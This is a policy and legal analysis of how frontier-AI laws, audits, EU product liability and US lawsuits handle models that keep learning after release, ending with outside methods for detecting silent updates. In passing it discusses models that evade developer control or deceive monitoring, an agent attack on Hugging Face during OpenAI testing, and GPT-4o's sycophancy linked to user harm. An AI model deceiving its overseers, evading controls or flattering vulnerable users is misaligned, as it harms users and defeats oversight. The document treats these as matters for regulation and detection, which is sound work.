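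Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents, but only large developers can be penalized for failing to do so.

### What developers have to disclose

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

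Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may publish it at the moment of release, so outsiders may not get a chance to object first.

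None of the laws defines "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer in effect sets its own threshold, because its framework must describe how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so they have no published threshold.

Other duties concern critical safety incidents and models in internal use, where Kwon and Casper found the gaps described earlier. The table compares these duties, using the AGORA text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

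| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred |
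| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois's law requires developers to register with the state and protect whistleblowers from 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

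### One update a week

In this example, a large developer retrains its chatbot on user ratings and releases a new version every week. Training the model has taken well over 10^26 operations, so all three laws apply once they are fully in force. The transparency report requirements would probably apply to its updates as follows.

| Update | Transparency report? |
|---|---|
| A routine version with similar test results | Probably not |
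| A version that flatters users much more | Only if the developer's own criteria cover this |
| A version that is much better at cyberattacks | Yes, under any sensible criteria |
| A successor trained from scratch | Yes, because it is a new model |
| A version that only employees use | No, but a summary of internal risk may cover it |

Most weeks, then, the developer would publish nothing under these laws. A series of small updates that adds up to a large change is harder to deal with. Suppose an update counts as substantial under the framework if it raises the model's score on a test of hacking skill by more than five points, and each week's training adds 0.3 points. If the developer compares each version with the previous week's, it never has to publish a report, although the score rises by 15.6 points in a year. If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, it has to publish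 reports after the 17th, 34th and 51st updates.

Either method seems to comply with the wording of the law, as long as the framework describes it. A regulator could still argue that a model 15 points better at hacking is "substantially modified" regardless of the framework, since the duty to publish a report is separate from the duty to have a framework. That argument has some merit, but the statute would give a court little help in deciding how much change counts as substantial.

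Even when a report is due, the developer does not have to describe the reward signal, the data from users, or how the new version differs from the previous one. A reader might learn that the new version passed its catastrophic-risk assessment but not that the developer had started rewarding it for thumbs-up ratings.

### Harms that fall below the threshold

The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

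- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

GPT-4o's flattery did none of these. The words "single incident" also matter for a model that learns from its users, because bad habits tend to cause harm one conversation at a time. If an update seriously harmed one in a million of a chatbot's 500 million users, 500 people would suffer, ten times the number in the definition, but in 500 separate incidents. A hiring tool that slowly becomes biased, or a coding agent that writes insecure code increasingly often, would usually fall outside the definition for similar reasons.

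The duty to report critical safety incidents covers slightly more. Developers must report even a single death or injury if it results from a "loss of control" of the model or from unauthorised access to its weights. The laws don't define loss of control, and the term may not cover a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

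The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may or may not qualify as a reportable incident. No deaths or injuries are known, so the deception category seems the most plausible. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI was testing its agents' skill at cyberattacks, so the exclusion might not apply. Whether the attack qualifies would then depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls and how much this increased the risk of a catastrophe. An attack on five outside services should be reportable regardless of how these questions are answered.

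A narrow definition keeps the laws focused on dangers that ordinary product and consumer law handles badly, and developers don't have to report every unpleasant conversation. But the laws mostly don't cover the changes that training on user approval is most likely to produce.

### What an annual auditor would see

From 2028, a large developer covered by the Illinois law must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the rules on frameworks and disclosure. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, describe any material deviations from the rules and recommend improvements.

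The developer that updates weekly would release and replace up to 52 versions between audits. The auditor could ask for a list of them and the company's reasons for treating each as minor, since the law grants access to all "reasonably necessary" materials. But the law requires the developer to keep only the audit report and unredacted copies of what it publishes, not old checkpoints, reward code or test results for versions that never needed a report. Unless the developer commits to fuller records in its framework, the evidence may no longer exist by the time of the audit.

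An auditor could read 52 short records, but retesting 52 models would be expensive, so the auditor would probably test a sample. If the company had wrongly classed two updates as minor, a random sample of ten would miss both about 65% of the time, and a sample of 26 would miss both about a quarter of the time. With Cursor's five-hour cycle, even reading the records would be a large job. It would be better to start with the updates that had the largest changes in test scores, user complaints or reward, if the developer has recorded these.

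The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable protection for valuable weights, but they make it harder to compare findings from year to year, especially if the developer changes auditors. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's right to see the report is also subject to redactions.

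More fundamentally, this is an audit of compliance, so an auditor could find that the developer fully followed its framework even as the model became steadily more dangerous in a way the framework didn't measure. The required assessment of internal controls might expose the weakness, and the auditor can recommend a remedy, but the law doesn't expressly require the developer to adopt it.

The California and Illinois laws protect employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of these laws. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. When a model changes every week, employees may be a more useful source than next year's audit because they could raise a problem sooner, though only for these two kinds of problem.

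### California's voluntary verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organisations", which the state will recognise as experts in assessing AI risks. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

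The idea of private oversight under public supervision draws heavily on "regulatory markets", a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their scheme, a government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must hire one of these regulators, which compete on cost and method. If a regulator's clients fail to meet the outcomes, the government can revoke that regulator's licence.

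Private regulation could suit models that keep changing, because a private regulator could connect its tests to a company's training system and revise them every month, which a legislature can't do. The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme works only if the government can measure the outcomes itself. It is unclear what the government would measure when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

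Early versions of SB 813 came fairly close to this proposal. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify models, and certification would have given developers immunity from civil claims, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under another version, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification would have given developers less protection. Courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when the plaintiff was injured, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. If a developer updated its model weekly, courts would have had to decide whether a certificate for one version of the model covered the next.

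The final law drops both benefits. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess, but not on terms that depend on the result. The law doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier, and Senator McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

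This is not much of a regulatory market, because no developer has to hire a verifier and the government sets no targets. It may still be useful, since a developer that needs an auditor for Illinois could choose one that California has designated, which would help to show the competence that Illinois requires. But the verifiers' annual reports to the state cover their methods, governance and funding, and need not include their findings about any particular model.

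The agency must consider whether applicants can assess a model "in operation". To make the scheme more useful for ongoing training, it could read this as requiring that they can repeat tests as the model changes. It could also ask verifiers to state which checkpoint they examined and when their conclusions expire.

### Regulating the company or the model

Under the three state laws, the duty to publish a transparency report depends on the model, so someone has to decide whether an updated version differs enough to require a new report. The framework, the audit, the whistleblower protections and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk apply to the company, regardless of which checkpoint it is running.

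Rules about the company have a practical advantage when a model changes every week, because the process that produces the weights might change only a few times a year. An auditor can examine how staff choose rewards, which tests a version has to pass and who can stop a release. The same rules can cover internal models and changes to system prompts, which don't necessarily produce a new public model. Banking supervisors similarly examine how a bank decides whom to lend to, rather than approving every loan. New York has put its new AI office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks.

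A company can follow its process and still release a bad model, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. A rule about the model itself, such as a maximum rate of sycophancy on a fixed test, could have blocked that version regardless of the company's paperwork, but someone would have had to think of sycophancy beforehand.

Large developers face penalties for breaking their own frameworks, which also gives them an incentive to write vague frameworks that promise little. New York's law guards against this slightly by requiring the framework to describe the developer's approach "in detail", a phrase that California's and Illinois's laws leave out.

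The laws' revenue and compute thresholds create other gaps. A start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue could retrain the model every day without having to publish a framework. A company whose specialised model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is outside these laws altogether, even if the model learns continuously from millions of users.

It is probably best to regulate the company's process from week to week and test the model itself less often. The existing laws would need only modest additions, requiring developers to compare each version with the last one they reported on, log every release, and keep enough old checkpoints for an auditor to test. New York may be able to do some of this without new legislation, because its AI office can adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology has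 a narrower task. From 2027 it must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but this duty does not cover the term "substantially modified".

### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

Only the attorneys general of the three states can sue for the main penalties. California has already sued OpenAI, but the "loss of control" that its attorney general described is a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if it caused death or bodily injury. The state might have a better chance of winning penalties under SB 53 by showing that OpenAI broke its own framework or made misleading statements about it. Even if each of the 80 incidents in the case were a violation, SB 53 penalties would total at most $80 million, so claims under other laws could matter more.

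The states' authority is in dispute. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws. IAPP describes the order as relying on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one by passing a law, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

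California and New York may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own. Illinois would let a developer satisfy its whole act by following a federal standard, but only if that standard requires similarly strong independent audits.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of frontier models operate across the country. A single federal law would spare developers some duplicated work, but it might not change much at first because the state laws are similar. The main drawback is that states would lose the ability to improve the rules. Under OpenAI's proposed framework, for example, New York's office could no longer tell a developer that updates its model weekly which version to use as its baseline.

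## Who is liable when a model learned the harmful behaviour after release

The state laws let attorneys general seek penalties from developers, but people who want compensation for harm usually have to sue. If a model learned the harmful behaviour after release, they first have to work out whom to sue.

### A developer, a software firm and an insurance agent

Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend illustrates the problem with the example of an insurance tool in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025). A developer makes a foundation model and takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software firm retrains the model for the insurance industry and sells it as a tool. The tool keeps learning as an insurance agent uses it, and eventually starts to discriminate illegally against clients, though the agent never intended it to.

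The argument for holding the agent liable is that the tool discriminated only after the agent's use had changed it. Liability would also give agents a reason to watch what their tools do. But an agent who sees forty clients a month could hardly detect a modest bias, and is much less able than the developer to understand or prevent it.

The software firm chose to adapt a general model to an industry with its own risks and rules. It could also compare results across all its customers, which no single agent can do. The firm could argue that it bought a model with working safeguards and couldn't foresee what each agent would teach it, but that defence is weaker if the firm chose the reward.

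The developer probably knows the most about how further training can erase safeguards, and it could restrict how customers retrain its model. But the version it released didn't discriminate, and it may never have seen the retrained version that did. If developers were liable for any harm their customers' retraining caused, they might forbid all retraining, including retraining that reduces bias.

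Wilf-Townsend argues more broadly that AI laboratories are good targets for regulation today because they both understand and control their models. Learning in use gives some of that control to users who know far less. He thinks this also weakens rules that target companies instead of models, because inspecting a developer's process reveals little about how a model changes later, while customers use it.

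This separation is smaller in the training loops that companies run today. Cursor's users influence the model through their reactions, but Cursor controls it by choosing the reward, running the training and releasing each version. If the software firm trained the insurance agent's tool on its own servers, it would have the same control and would be the best first target for liability. If the agent's copy learned on the agent's own computer, where no one else could reach it, Wilf-Townsend's problem would apply in full. Agents who deliberately taught the tool to discriminate should be liable, but Wilf-Townsend warns that such users may be hard to detect or unable to pay.

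### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It covers products that enter the EU market from 9 December 2026. The EU corrected the wording in May 2026 because the original text said "after 9 December", which left products marketed on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

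The Directive expressly treats software as a product. Its recitals cover AI systems, including those used through the cloud or "supplied through a software-as-a-service model", but exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, doubts that the rules reach an online chatbot whose answers harm someone, for example through bad medical advice to a user with a fever. The recitals weaken part of this argument by covering online services, but a chatbot's maker could still argue that the answers are information. A claimant could reply that the defect lies in the system that generated the answer and in the training that made it likely. The claimant's argument seems better, but the courts will have to settle the question.

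Under European Union product liability law, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. According to the law's recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A company therefore can't avoid liability by showing that nobody programmed the behaviour.

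Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. For a model that keeps learning, this defence would cover almost everything it learned after release. The Directive removes the defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises the change, or if it can supply updates. A company that hosts a model and retrains it clearly has control. A company that only publishes weights for download probably doesn't control what others do with them.

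A manufacturer can also still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. Under the recitals, the test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the company itself knew, and it covers the whole period in which the company controlled the product. Williams and colleagues published their experiments on user approval in 2024, so a developer that now trains on approval would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the resulting manipulation. Member states may restrict this defence.

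### Applying the Directive to the insurance tool

According to Wilf-Townsend, the insurance example falls outside the Directive. Claimants can recover only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under the recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss don't trigger liability by themselves. A client who paid too much because of their race would have to rely on other law, such as anti-discrimination or data-protection rules.

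The AI Liability Directive would have helped that client by making existing kinds of fault-based claims easier to prove, though it would not have created a new right to compensation. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose and preserve evidence about a high-risk system. If a company disobeyed, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Once a claimant had established fault, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault led to the system's output. These rules would have covered professional users as well as providers. Without them, the client depends on ordinary national rules of proof.

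The Directive would cover a slightly different version of the example. Suppose the tool also decides whether the insurer pays for medical treatment. It learns to refuse payment more often to one ethnic group, and a client's illness gets worse as a result.

The software firm would be liable as the manufacturer, because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. It designed the tool to learn from agents, so it would have trouble arguing that the learning was outside its control. The agent's contribution wouldn't reduce what the firm owes the client.

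The developer could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. The client might argue that the model's safeguards should have survived the kind of retraining the developer encouraged. The developer could answer that the defect came from the tool's design, or that it arose after the model left the developer's control. The second answer would be harder to defend if the developer still hosted the model and could update it.

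The agent would probably not count as a manufacturer. The Directive extends that status to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Ordinary use of a tool designed to learn doesn't fit this description, though the agent might still be liable for negligence under national law.

If the firm and the developer were both liable, the client could claim the full amount from either one, and no contract could limit that right. The company that paid could then try to recover a share from the other. This is a sensible answer to Wilf-Townsend's question because the companies, rather than the injured person, would have to work out whose training caused the problem.

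### When the ten years start again

Claimants have three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation expires ten years after the product entered the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period. According to the recitals, continuous learning can cause such a modification, which is dated from when the change "is actually made".

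Suppose the insurance tool entered the market in March 2027 and learned the harmful behaviour in 2036. A client injured in January 2037 would have only two months to sue. If the learning counted as a substantial modification, the client could sue until 2046, subject to the three-year limit.

However, the Directive uses product-safety law's definition of substantial modification where one exists. Under the AI Act, changes from learning aren't substantial if the provider of a high-risk system planned and assessed them beforehand, so planning for them would also leave the original expiry date for liability in place. Where safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee it and it creates a new hazard or alters or increases an existing one. Both tests are hard to apply to gradual drift, because there may be no single day on which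 the modification became substantial.

Izquierdo Grau thinks a fixed period is poorly suited to products that keep changing. The European Law Institute had proposed lifting the ten-year limit for harm from machine learning unless the manufacturer proved that the defect had been there from the start, but lawmakers didn't adopt this. He accepts that ten years may be enough in practice, because products become obsolete quickly. That seems right for chatbots, but less so for a medical device or an insurance system that a company keeps for decades.

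### What claimants can demand to see

Under the Directive, claimants who present enough evidence to make their case plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, the court can also require the defendant to compile new documents from existing records. The injured client could therefore ask for a list of the model versions that handled the case and the changes made to the reward between them.

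If the defendant doesn't disclose what it must, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or lacked a logging function that the law required. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

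These rules help claimants a great deal, but the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that routinely deleted old checkpoints before anyone complained could not hand them over, and might not trigger the presumption for failing to disclose. The rule on excessive difficulty could still help the claimant, who would have to show, without access to the model, that a defect was likely.

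### The American chatbot lawsuits

In the United States, state law governs most of these claims. A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Strict product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it generally applies only to products. Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains.

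The main ruling so far comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, along with Google and the app's founders, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed most of the others to proceed (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025).

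Lawyers disagree about what the ruling decided. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product for these claims because they concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the question remained open. The first reading seems closer to the ruling, but the court was deciding whether the case could continue, and at that stage judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. It did not find that the app was defective or had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the claims did not go to trial (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

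Much of the litigation now concerns OpenAI. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases, including *Raine v. OpenAI*. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequately testing the effects of its "sycophantic design". The coordination order puts similar cases before one court and doesn't address whether the allegations are true.

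Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denies liability. The family's lawyer, quoted by ThePrint, objected that the company had blamed Adam for breaking its terms of use. OpenAI has since added parental controls and alerts.

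In another of the coordinated cases, Zane Shamblin's family alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg continue its own case against OpenAI. Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. His mother's estate had already sued in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge considered the two cases different enough to proceed at the same time, but he didn't decide whether the chatbot was to blame.

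Three more lawsuits followed in October, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose father alleges that ChatGPT led him to see death as freedom. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described families still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held liable. There is no clear public sign that the San Francisco court has decided whether ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls "a software-based service", is a product.

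Courts in earlier social-media cases took different approaches to whether a platform is a product. National Law Review cites a California court that considered Facebook more like a service, and a federal court that examined each disputed feature separately. The second approach would suit claims about training, because a plaintiff could challenge a particular feature, such as a reward for thumbs-up ratings, without proving that the whole chatbot is a product.

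Plaintiffs who allege a defective design may also need to show that a safer design was feasible. National Law Review suggests that this could be difficult with language models, because no programmer writes the rule that produces a particular answer. Frequent retraining may make this easier, because plaintiffs could point to an earlier version that handled the same conversation safely.

### Which version caused the harm?

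Dates already matter in the OpenAI cases. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released the update that it later withdrew for being too flattering, so that update can't have caused his death. Soelberg killed his mother more than three months after the rollback. Both cases therefore depend largely on other versions, or on a design feature that the versions shared. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the coordinated suits in its *Case Update* as arising from OpenAI's "GPT-4o product", but OpenAI had already changed that product's behaviour several times.

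Claimants often have a transcript of what the chatbot told them. If the company has kept the checkpoints, an expert could replay the conversation on the version that produced the harmful answer and on an earlier one. Suppose the harmful answer appears in 15% of attempts on the later version and 3% on the earlier one. If the update only ever made that answer more likely, the chance that the answer was due to the update is

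(15 − 3) / 15 = 80%

American civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, so this would be good evidence that the update caused the answer. If the earlier version gave the harmful answer in 10% of attempts, the probability that the update caused it would fall to 33%. The update becomes the more likely explanation only if the rate of harmful answers more than doubles. A family would still have to prove that the answer contributed to the death, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will be the central question in negligence and wrongful-death claims.

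This test can miss a change that builds up gradually. If each weekly update raises the rate by a tenth, eight updates more than double it, though no single update comes close. The expert should therefore also compare the harmful version with a much older one. A fair replay needs the system prompt, the chatbot's memory of the user and the settings used that day.

Existing rules preserve only part of this evidence.

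| Record | How long | Would it identify the checkpoint and the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system, under the EU AI Act | At least six months | Only if the provider chose to log the version; the reward isn't included |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system, under the same Act | Ten years after marketing | It describes the system and its planned changes, but needn't include old weights |
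| Model documentation under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice | Ten years after release | It describes the model in general terms |
| Unredacted copies of safety documents published under California's SB 53 | Five years | Only if the developer wrote about them |
| Evidence relevant to an expected US lawsuit | Until the case ends | Yes, if it still exists when the duty begins |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is much shorter than the three years European claimants have to sue, and the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The American duty to preserve evidence is broader but begins only when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A company that releases a new version every five hours could replace its model hundreds of times before a family finds the transcript and calls a lawyer.

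A better rule would require companies to keep the records an auditor would want, including every released checkpoint and its reward code, for as long as someone could still bring a claim. Companies wouldn't have to keep the training conversations, because an auditor can run a replay without them.

In the insurance case, copies of the model from three moments would settle much of the dispute. Suppose the developer's original model wrongly refuses treatment to 2% of the affected group, the retrained tool refuses it to 3% on the day of sale, and the agent's version refuses it to 12% a year later. Nine of the ten added percentage points arose while the tool was learning from use. If only the last copy survived, the client could probably still win, but the software firm and the developer could each blame the other's training without being able to prove it.

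## What outsiders can check: the silent-updates scorecard and reward reports

Customers, researchers and journalists depend on what the developer publishes and on what they can measure by using the model. Unlike a family that sues the developer, they can't ask a court for old checkpoints and training records.

Neither protects them much from silent updates, which are changes to a deployed system's behaviour that the company doesn't disclose under a named version and date. A silent update can come from retraining or from a new system prompt, safety filter or routing rule.

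### Which model did the company test?

The Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how well outsiders can trace a published safety evaluation to the model a company is serving. It covers nine companies that offer their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts, such as Together AI and Amazon's Bedrock, which run models for customers.

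One person scored the nine providers on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary access to each company's API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to a model). An independent audit then checked the scores against the evidence. The providers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points.

| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version or date identifiers in model names | 9 |
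| A public changelog | 8 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| An exact version that customers can keep using | 5 |
| A record of behaviour changes in individual versions | 3 or 4 |
| Terms that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |
| The exact version used in its safety evaluation | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

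The published results are inconsistent on the record of behaviour changes, giving both three and four. With either figure, companies announce new models far more reliably than they explain changes to existing ones.

A complete chain of evidence would link the model name that the API returns to the exact version in the safety evaluation, and that version to the content policy that applied to it. For GPT-5, the first link is missing. OpenAI's system card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't show how the two sets of names correspond. An auditor who tests the dated version and gets a worse safety score can't tell whether OpenAI evaluated a different version, changed the system since, or measured differently.

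Anthropic comes closest to closing this gap. It says in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released version, which customers can request by name. But some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards, so not all of them describe the released model. Customers also can't tell from the name whether the weights, system prompt and filters behind it are the ones Anthropic tested.

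Google and Anthropic document aliases that are designed to point to newer models over time, and DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases in turn over 19 months. None of the seven providers that run a public chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. A regulator who sees a chatbot flattering its users therefore can't tell whether companies that build on the API are getting the same model.

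The same model can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API doesn't. Hosts can also save money by running a model at lower numerical precision, which can change its answers. Together AI discloses the precision it uses for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq doesn't.

The scores measure public evidence, so a company with excellent internal records could still do badly. The count of companies that restrict benchmarking may also be a little high. Cohere prohibits it explicitly, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which may or may not cover an academic audit. Still, a researcher who could lose access has reason to be careful. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking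 among its concerns. The scorecard proposes legal protection for good-faith testing by auditors and researchers who disclose their methods and notify the provider.

### What a content hash can prove

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, already provides part of the missing chain. It labels every deployed version with a content hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a different hash. Old versions remain available under their hashes, so an evaluator who records a hash can test the same version months later.

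Hashes help less when a model changes several times a day. At Cursor's pace, a company would publish about 1,750 hashes a year. Outsiders could tell from them that two versions differ but not by how much, because changing one weight alters the hash as thoroughly as retraining the whole model. A safety evaluation tied to Monday morning's hash would describe a model that customers had stopped using by the afternoon. Keeping every old version ready for queries would also cost far more than storing it, because each version needs hardware to run on.

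The hash also has to cover the system prompt, filters and other software, or the company could change the product without changing the hash. Outsiders who can't see the weights have to trust the company to serve the version it names. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for trust, but they are still too slow. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one method, zkLLM, needs several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. A faster method, TOPLOC, still needs the provider's cooperation.

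A more practical use of hashes would be for the company to record each version's hash and the time it went live in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. The log would reveal nothing about the weights. But if the company later had to give a court the checkpoint that answered a particular user, and it handed over a safer one instead, the hash wouldn't match the one logged for that time.

### Detecting a change from outside

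Outsiders can often tell that a model has changed even when they can't identify the version. Detecting changes can help providers too, since some are accidental. Chauvin and colleagues note in a later paper that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The cheapest method uses log probabilities. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record these numbers. They repeat this to collect a sample, do the same later, and calculate

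S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens that appear in the results, aᵢ is token i's average log probability in the first sample, and bᵢ is its average in the second. S is rarely zero even for an unchanged model, because the other requests that a server processes at the same time slightly affect the arithmetic. The researchers therefore shuffle all the results into two random groups many times. If the shuffled groups almost never differ as much as the real samples, the model has probably changed.

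A test of the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models gave an AUC of 0.915. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen test of a changed model scores higher than a randomly chosen test of an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The false-alarm rate is a separate measure that depends on where the auditor sets the threshold.

Hourly checks with the log-probability method would cost about $0.14 a year for each endpoint (a particular model served by a particular provider). Asking 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year and gave an AUC of 0.878. The margins of error for the two methods' AUCs overlap, so the log-probability method's overall advantage in accuracy is uncertain. It was clearly better, though, at detecting very small changes, such as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

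Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that needs only the model's text. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. If z₁ and z₂ are the scores that the model gives the two tokens, the odds of the first over the second are

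exp((z₁ − z₂)/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. When the two tokens' scores are tied, the odds are even at any temperature. If T is 0.001 and an update then moves the first token's score ahead by 0.01, the odds become e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to one, and an answer that used to vary becomes constant. If the first token had started a full point ahead, the model would have chosen it practically every time both before and after the update, and nobody would have noticed a difference.

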